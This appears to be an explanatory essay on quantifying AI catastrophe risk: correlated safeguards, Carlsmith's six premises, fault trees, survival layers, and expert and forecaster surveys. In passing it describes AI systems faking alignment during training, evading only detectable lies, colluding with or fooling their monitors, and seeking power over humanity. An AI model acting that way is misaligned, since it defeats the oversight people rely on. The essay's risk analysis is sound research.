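Dependence between safeguards can matter much more than dependence between routes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and suppose that disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, which is worse than relying on a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

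Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed alignment techniques against seven general ways they might fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are all relatively cheap, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if an AI system learned early in training to pretend that it shared human goals. Using them together may therefore provide much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

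Two other techniques complement each other better. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and the other is representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only weakness that clearly affects both is that a system might generalise dangerously from its alignment training. But they call their analysis exploratory and uncertain, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

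One recommendation is that researchers often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time, and always when the first has also failed, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, that chance is only 2%.

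Developers who rely on several safeguards need evidence that they won't fail together. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers an AI agent with other models monitoring it. Occasional unrelated mistakes may be harmless if several models have to misbehave at once to cause harm. But the agent might coordinate with the monitors or find one trick that fools them all, so developers should list the possible sources of correlation and show that each is unlikely. The list could still omit a cause that nobody has thought of, and that cause could defeat every safeguard.

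The same problem can affect defences outside the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also support recovery from it. If a government runs its AI monitoring and its emergency food supply over the same network, one attack could disable both. Separate backups would help against several routes.

Another approach is to look for causes that appear in many minimal sets. Weak safeguards and poor crisis response are natural candidates because they contribute to several routes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a related method, bottleneck analysis, for finding the stages of a causal chain where intervention would most effectively disrupt the whole process.

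However, fixing a common cause the same way everywhere can create a new common cause, like the AI system shared by the ten power grids. Suppose ten developers use separate safeguards that each fail 10% of the time independently. There is about a 65% chance that at least one fails, but practically no chance that they all do. If all ten switch to one shared safeguard that fails 5% of the time, both chances become 5%. The shared safeguard is much better if a single uncontrolled system would be enough for disaster, but separate safeguards are better if the other developers' systems could contain one that went wrong.

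## Models that put numbers on the conditions

Most of the probabilities in the examples so far were invented. A few researchers have broken an AI catastrophe down into conditions and estimated how likely each one is. They differ in what they count as a catastrophe and how far ahead they look, so similar results can mean different things.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument requires six things to be true by then:

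1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
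4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, so the overall probability is their product. The three shown multiply to 20.8%. His overall estimate was about 5%, which means he gave the last three premises a combined probability of roughly 24% if the first three hold.

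In the model, humans as a whole could permanently lose power to many competing AI systems, not only to a single dominant one. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single person rules the world.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems that seek power might fail to get it. They would need money, computing power and either people or robots to act for them, and laboratories and factories are hard to hide. People might also contain a series of increasingly serious incidents and respond with product recalls, new laws or even a global ban. But he warns against relying on this. People can notice a problem without solving it, as with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. And a system trained not to lie may learn only to avoid lies that people would detect.

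Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented his work, had objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Carlsmith had said he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity.

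He also had reasons to think the estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

Progress since 2021 has mainly affected the premises about feasibility and incentives. AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in writing and can carry out attacks on simulated computer networks that would take a human expert many hours. It is less clear how well they understand what they could do with power, but a 65% chance of building such systems by 2070 now looks low. Developers have also put a lot of effort into AI agents, which weakens the argument that nobody would want systems that plan.

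If both probabilities were raised to 100% and the others stayed the same, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5% to just under 10%. His revised figure is higher than that, so he probably became more worried about at least one other premise. The Hugging Face breach resembles the early warnings he described, but it caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

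*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for an older picture of the danger, in which an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. The superintelligence then causes a "major global catastrophe", which may or may not be human extinction.

The top of the tree has the form

D = (S and B and C) and (H and A and N).

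In the first bracket, superintelligence of this kind is possible (S), people build the AI system that starts the process (B) and containment fails (C). In the second, people fail to make the system's goals safe (H), the system doesn't make them safe itself (A) and nothing deters it from acting on them (N). All six conditions are necessary in the model.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. Their diagrams instead show where safeguards could act. For example, containment might rely on restrictions built into the AI system, other AI systems that keep it in check, or technology that enhances human abilities. They note that each could fail. Human enhancement might come too late, and the first AI systems would have to be willing and able to stop later ones.

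Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. If a superintelligence ruled over people but let them live comfortably, that would be disempowerment under Carlsmith's argument, and probably an existential catastrophe, but it would not be a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's tree.

Confinement looks more likely to fail today than it might have in 2016. Their examples of confinement include AI systems that can only answer questions and systems with no connection to the outside world. Since then, developers have given AI agents tools and network access, and agents have attacked real organisations during evaluations. But it remains unproven that an AI system could improve itself all the way to superintelligence.

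The tree also covers only catastrophes that require a decisive advantage. Even exact values for its six inputs would leave out the risk from others, such as the wars Sotala describes between AI systems that act early.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from the opposite end, by asking how humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
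- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight.* People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

One working layer is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, B, A and O for the failure of the technical limits, the ban, alignment and oversight gives

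P(destruction) = P(T) × P(B | T) × P(A | T and B) × P(O | T and B and A).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

"Destruction" here includes extinction, near-extinction (a drastically smaller population for thousands of years) and a loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny). It excludes futures in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The period considered is a few thousand years.

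The worked examples give each layer a chance of success, assuming that the earlier ones have failed:

| Outlook | Technical limits | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
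| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

These outlooks are illustrations and don't come from a survey. Cappelen and colleagues also report a risk of destruction between roughly 24% and 81% for somebody who gives each layer a 5–25% chance of working. The lower figure should be about 32%, because the chance that all four layers fail is then 0.75⁴, or 0.316.

Disagreements about single layers multiply. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper says this about their chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three.)

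Cappelen and colleagues reject strong optimism and think the risk is significant, for example "at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment or oversight would have to succeed in more than three-quarters of the remaining futures to keep the total risk below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but whether 75% is too optimistic depends on how good the arguments against each layer are.

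Technical limits that stopped AI at roughly human level might not help. Software is easy to copy, so a huge number of cooperating AI systems might gain power without any of them being superintelligent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this danger "supernumerosity". A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every company and state could gain by breaking it.

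Alignment in this model requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. But Cappelen and colleagues expect conflicts over resources and control, which could give AI systems such a reason. Indifference might not last either, because if AI systems left for space without harming anybody, companies would go back to developing ones they could use.

The long period matters a lot for oversight. If the risk were 0.1% a year, independently of other years, the chance of destruction over 3,000 years would be about 95%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an annual risk of less than about 1 in 58,000. AI might help people reduce the risk that far, but Cappelen and colleagues expect times when new capabilities outpace the safeguards. Someone interested only in this century could reasonably give both oversight and a ban much better odds, so Cappelen and colleagues' 5% isn't comparable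 with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

Each probability in the formula already takes the earlier failures into account, so the formula doesn't assume that the layers are independent. But people may fill it in with their general opinion of each layer instead. If the moderate optimist decides that oversight would work only 20% of the time, rather than 50%, in a world where alignment has failed, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%.

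There is good reason to expect such a connection. Cappelen and colleagues first describe the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For instance, an AI system in conflict with people is harder to monitor.

They also acknowledge that other survival stories may exist. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. They consider a stable stand-off between misaligned AI systems as one candidate, but treat it as an extreme case of oversight.

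### Vredenburgh's objection

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies that one working layer may not be enough. Even if technical limits prevented anyone from building an extremely powerful AI system, humanity could still be exposed to accumulative risk, which can arise from ordinary AI systems.

She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen even if no single bank is powerful. Banks gradually keep less cash, and for years nothing seems wrong because a bank that runs short can borrow from the others. Eventually the whole system has too little cash, and a shock makes it collapse.

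The comparison also casts doubt on whether a ban would come in time. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more likely causes of a ban, but a system that is slowly becoming fragile may have no serious accident until it is too late. Vredenburgh recommends looking for fragility directly, as central banks do when they test how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

She also doubts that politicians would ban dangerous AI as a precaution. If 1,000 separate decisions to deploy AI each added an independent 0.01% risk, the total would be about 9.5%. No single decision would look dangerous enough to forbid, and each would bring benefits.

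To account for her main objection, one would have to add the term

P(technical limits hold) × P(accumulative disaster | technical limits hold).

Suppose the second probability is 4%, an invented figure. The moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 8.25%, and the strong optimist's jumps from 0.01% to about 3.6%. The objection makes the most difference to people who rely heavily on technical limits. (A ban on powerful systems would need a similar term, since it too might leave ordinary ones in use.)

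Cappelen and colleagues could answer that technical limits count as a success only if AI remains too weak to threaten humanity's survival at all. They already interpret the technical plateau strictly enough to rule out destruction by terrorists who use AI. But ruling out accumulative risk as well would make the plateau less likely, because society might become dangerously fragile with AI no more capable than today's. The lower chance of a plateau would also raise the total risk, though by a different calculation.

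How much it should rise depends on the accumulative hypothesis, whose weakest point is the step from collapse to permanent loss. Vredenburgh's reply shows that the formula leaves something out, but doesn't give a probability for it.

### Are long chains biased?

Critics also object to multiplying many probabilities at all. Yudkowsky calls the supposed mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his own estimate.

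People estimating the probability of a later premise may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones are already true. In a world where power-seeking AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, safeguards have probably failed badly, so people should expect less of later safeguards than they would today. Estimators who don't adjust for this treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

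People who estimate the probability of each premise may be reluctant to call anything very likely. Someone who never goes above 80% would give an argument with six premises at most a 26% chance and one with ten premises at most 11%, even if every premise were almost certain. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false, so the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound.

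The same reluctance can raise the estimate if one lists the conditions for safety instead. Suppose six things must go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all six go right is 26%, so the chance of disaster is 74%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticises Carlsmith for focusing on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. It says this may lead readers to underestimate the risk, and compares the criticism to Soares's argument that any one of several failures could lead to disaster.

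Critch and Tsimerman describe five kinds of omnicide, all of which humanity has to prevent to survive. They don't assign probabilities. If each kind had a 90% chance of being prevented, given that the previous ones had been, the chance of preventing all five would be about 59%.

Carlsmith replies that some events do require many conditions, and that using fewer premises, or simply guessing the final probability, can hide how many there are. To check his estimate, he restated the argument with fewer premises and also in terms of how things could go well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

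The forum estimate of 5.25% for a first AGI project, mentioned earlier, is a good example of when it is justified to require several conditions together, because a system with no reason to take over, or too little power to succeed, would not cause a disaster by this route.

So a long chain of conditions isn't by itself evidence of bias. Critics who think any one of several routes would be enough to cause disaster could make their case more persuasive by publishing a model with their own routes and probabilities, which others could examine in the same way.

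### Distributions instead of single values

Another response is to keep the chain of conditions but replace each single probability with a distribution. *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) takes this approach. In this kind of model, a computer draws a probability for each condition from a plausible range, multiplies the probabilities, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks.

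A simplified example shows why this can change how the risk looks. Suppose there are six conditions, and experts can't decide whether the probability of each is 10% or 90%. If both are equally plausible, the average is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 1.6%. Now suppose that a computer chooses 10% or 90% separately for each condition:

| How many of the six conditions are at 90% | How often this occurs | Risk of disaster |
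|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |

The average risk is still 1.6%, but the median is only 0.07%. More than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 in which all six probabilities are high. The risk might therefore be tiny, with a small chance that it is very large. If so, finding out which is true would be valuable.

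Someone who can't tell the cases apart should use the average, not the median, as the probability of disaster. The average is more than twenty times higher.

The main criticism of the model is that its distributions express uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether all six conditions are necessary. If there is another route to disaster, the model's estimate leaves out that risk, even if the distributions are perfect. Critics add that conjunctive models, which require every condition to hold, are biased towards low probabilities, usually under 5%, whatever the subject. One reply is that "bias" is the wrong word, because what matters is whether the world works as the model describes.

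The computer in the example chose each value separately, but the uncertainties may also be connected. If all six probabilities were high together or low together, for instance because alignment is either very hard or fairly easy, the average risk would be about 27% instead of 1.6%. Drawing the values separately can therefore leave out most of the risk while appearing to treat uncertainty more carefully.

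### Extinction and collapse in the models

None of these models gives separate probabilities for extinction and collapse.

| Model | Outcome it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe, by 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Barrett and Baum | Major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | No probability |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy within a few thousand years | 0.01% to 66% in the examples |
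| Forum estimate | AI takeover or "doom" | 5.25% for the first project, about 25% overall |
| *"Dissolving" AI Risk* | Whichever outcome the underlying chain describes | A distribution |

Carlsmith's total includes futures in which everyone survives and leaves out some in which civilisation collapses. For example, power-seeking AI systems might wreck civilisation and then stop running for lack of electricity. They would no longer have power over the survivors, so the premise about permanent disempowerment could be false. In that case, the total would exclude this collapse.

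Converting his figure into a probability of extinction requires the probability that everyone dies after humanity loses power. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, so a 10% chance of disempowerment would give a 2.5% chance of extinction. This is only a rough calculation, because the two define the loss of power differently and Greenblatt counts some futures with living humans as extinction.

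Barrett and Baum's tree would be easier to adapt. Someone could split its top event into extinction and collapse and list the further conditions for extinction, such as a way to reach isolated communities. But the collapse estimate would still omit wars, misuse and infrastructure failures that don't involve a superintelligence.

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions can replace P(doom) with "P(gloom)". The four layers might still be useful, but their probabilities would have to change. Technical limits would offer less protection, because AI systems too weak to destroy humanity could still help to kill millions of people.

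An event tree would be a natural way to separate the outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that such a tree starts with an initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. The four survival layers already resemble one. After the last layer fails, the tree could branch on whether anyone survives, whether the survivors can rebuild and whether they regain control over their future. Extinction and collapse would then be at the ends of different branches, each with its own probability.

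## What surveys and forecasters say about each outcome

Most surveys, like the models above, don't separate extinction from lesser disasters. The best-known exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held in 2022 and wrote up in 2023. Its participants gave separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

### The persuasion tournament

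FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants. One consisted of experts in fields related to existential risk. The other consisted of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. There were 169 participants in total, apparently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A forum post by FRI and Rose Hadshar gives these numbers the other way round, but it also says that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

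From June to October, the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and FRI awarded prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so FRI also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the other participants' forecasts and those who came closest got the highest scores.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in population below 5,000. This is looser than the strict definition, but Rodriguez's estimates suggest that a population that small would probably die out anyway.

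These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Group and date | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

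Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Some teams argued that it would be extremely hard to reduce the population below 5,000, since about two million people live in the Sahara and uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. One team argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate people in remote places, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons. Others replied that AI systems might use up resources that people need or make the Earth uninhabitable.

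### What the ratios mean

Dividing a single forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives their probability of extinction given a catastrophe, because any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe. If the population never fell by more than 10% in any five years, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100. The tournament's definition of catastrophe therefore includes takeovers that kill everyone without a prior collapse, so the ratios don't directly measure how likely the survivors of a collapse would be to die out.

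The ratio of two medians is a much rougher guide, because the forecaster in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Three invented forecasters can have the same medians as the AI experts:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| B | 12% | 0.6% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Median | 12% | 3% | 10% |

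Dividing the medians gives 25%, but none of the three believes that, and the median of their conditional probabilities is 10%. To find the tournament's real figure, one would have to calculate each participant's ratio and then take the median.

The ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts also varies a lot between groups. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 5%. For the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, the ratio was 8%. FRI and Hadshar list Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction, a ratio of 48%. In an older survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, the estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction, which taken literally would mean that a disaster on that scale always kills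 everyone.

### Adding up the causes

The superforecasters also forecast other dangers. For 2100, their medians were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total when asked directly | 9.05% | 1% |

They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. Their probability of extinction was about 18% of their probability of catastrophe for AI, and about 2% for nuclear weapons. This fits the earlier argument that nobody would be hunting the survivors of a nuclear war.

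The forecasts for each cause of catastrophe add up to slightly less than the direct forecast for catastrophe from any cause. For extinction, they add up to less than half of the direct forecast. Forecasters may have had other causes in mind, or may have been inconsistent when dealing with such small numbers. Overlap between the causes can't explain the gaps, because it would make the total smaller than the sum.

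Medians also don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. If three people each give a different cause a 3% chance and the other causes no chance, the median for every cause is zero, although all three put the total at 3%. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey held after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that discussing the subject might spread dangerous information.

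AI accounts for 81% of the extinction risk if the denominator is the sum, and 38% if it is the direct total. Anyone who quotes either figure as "AI's share" should say which denominator they used.

### Forecasts from 2026

FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a round from May and June 2026, which used the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

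Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that the AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two panels contain different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

This time FRI calculated each respondent's ratio, though for a different question. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one. The published highlights give no figures for extinction, but they include a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

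MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another recent study, uses "catastrophic" for something in between: an outcome that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or has intangible effects on the scale of civilisation. It presents the views of 272 international experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years from 18 of the 24.

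FRI's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths. In the MIT study, a financial loss with no deaths can qualify, and the $100 billion threshold is only about five times the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people reported to the FBI in 2025. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Neither gives a separate probability for civilisational collapse, since even 800 million deaths might cause a collapse or society might recover.

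### AI Impacts and the combined question

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, from 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. In one version of one question, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

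This question combines two of the outcomes that the first section kept apart. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI will take permanent control, but no chance that it will kill everyone, should answer 10%. So should one who sees a 10% chance of human extinction and otherwise expects no lasting harm. We can't tell from their answers how much of the 10% is extinction. The question leaves out recoverable collapse, and it isn't clear whether irreversible collapse would count as "disempowerment".

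Answers also varied with the wording of the question when AI Impacts put several versions to different people in 2023. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction. Again, the phrase "as serious as" could include many outcomes besides extinction.

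AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%, so wording seems to have had little effect on the average this time. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the versions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

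The median doubled in a year while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, probably because researchers tend to give round numbers. If many of them answer 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Wording had a far larger effect on another question in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The survey team doesn't know why the dates are so far apart.

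### What people mean by p(doom)

In September 2026, newspapers reported alarming probabilities after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use p(doom) only for extinction, while others include civilisational collapse or loss of human control.

The article lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, but does not specify which outcome each meant. Dario Amodei gives 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which could be any of the three. Yann LeCun gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

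Other reports from the same month are more specific:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not reported |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | The very near term |

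Hubinger's estimate comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the timeframe as "this decade" instead, which would leave only about four years. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda calling his own figure "ridiculously high". Irving's estimate is in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

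These people shouldn't be ranked by their numbers, because the numbers are estimates of different outcomes. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of permanent disempowerment or worse, and another gives a 10% chance of extinction. If the first thinks that a quarter of those futures end in extinction, as Greenblatt does for takeovers, that person's estimate for extinction is 5%, half the second person's. Averaging the 20% and the 10% gives 15%, which isn't an estimate of either outcome.

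### How far to trust the numbers

Hinton says anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". He has a point, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check forecasters against.

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that answers are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives no clear reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%.

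Waiting won't help much to show which group is right either. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030 and the experts gave 99.65%, so reaching 2030 without one should shift anyone's relative confidence in the two groups by only about a third of a per cent. Even a century without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI researchers' answers partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Palisade Research, which interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series, says that its sample isn't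 representative and includes a disproportionate number of people from safety teams.

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues to its latest survey, but only about 10% replied. If the others would have given an average half as high, the mean for everyone invited would be about 10% instead of 18%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nearly all respondents answer the questions about extinction, so those answers don't come only from worried respondents. But worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply to the survey at all. Portfolio adds that the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since they publish less than they used to.

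The tournament had the same problem. A commenter on FRI's announcement notes that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to take AI risk seriously, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in unconventional ideas.

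Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that AI Impacts' phrasing of its question encourages people to take an apocalypse seriously. There is evidence that phrasing can greatly affect estimates of small probabilities. Members of the public surveyed by FRI gave a median estimate for extinction of 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

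An FRI employee expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter. If people struggle with small probabilities, their forecasts of extinction are probably less reliable than their forecasts of catastrophe, which also makes the ratio between the two less reliable.

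Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the latest survey, that date was 2042. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, but training GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million by early 2023. The experts' median, $65 million, was closer. Such results are slightly unfair to sceptics, because forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong before their deadlines and forecasts of fast progress can't.

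Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the risk by the same amount. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The 0.225% differs from the earlier 0.38% because not everyone answered the later survey.) Somebody who thinks the superforecasters were too sceptical about AGI could raise their estimate to about 1% and still accept the rest of their reasoning. That would still be far below the experts' 6%, so the two groups must also disagree about what AGI would do.

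Discussion doesn't seem to resolve this disagreement. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though FRI offered money for persuading others. FRI later brought together 22 people with opposing views. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, so an average of about 10% would describe neither group.

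People still have to judge how likely these disasters are when deciding how much to spend on preventing them, and stating a probability makes that judgement easier for others to see and criticise. The numbers are most useful for comparing the same people's answers to carefully defined questions. For example, superforecasters ranked AI below nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe but above them as a cause of extinction, which is informative whether the true risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. The ranking may also be wrong, but the superforecasters gave reasons that others can check.

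A risk can also be important even if its estimated probability is low. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending money on such risks.
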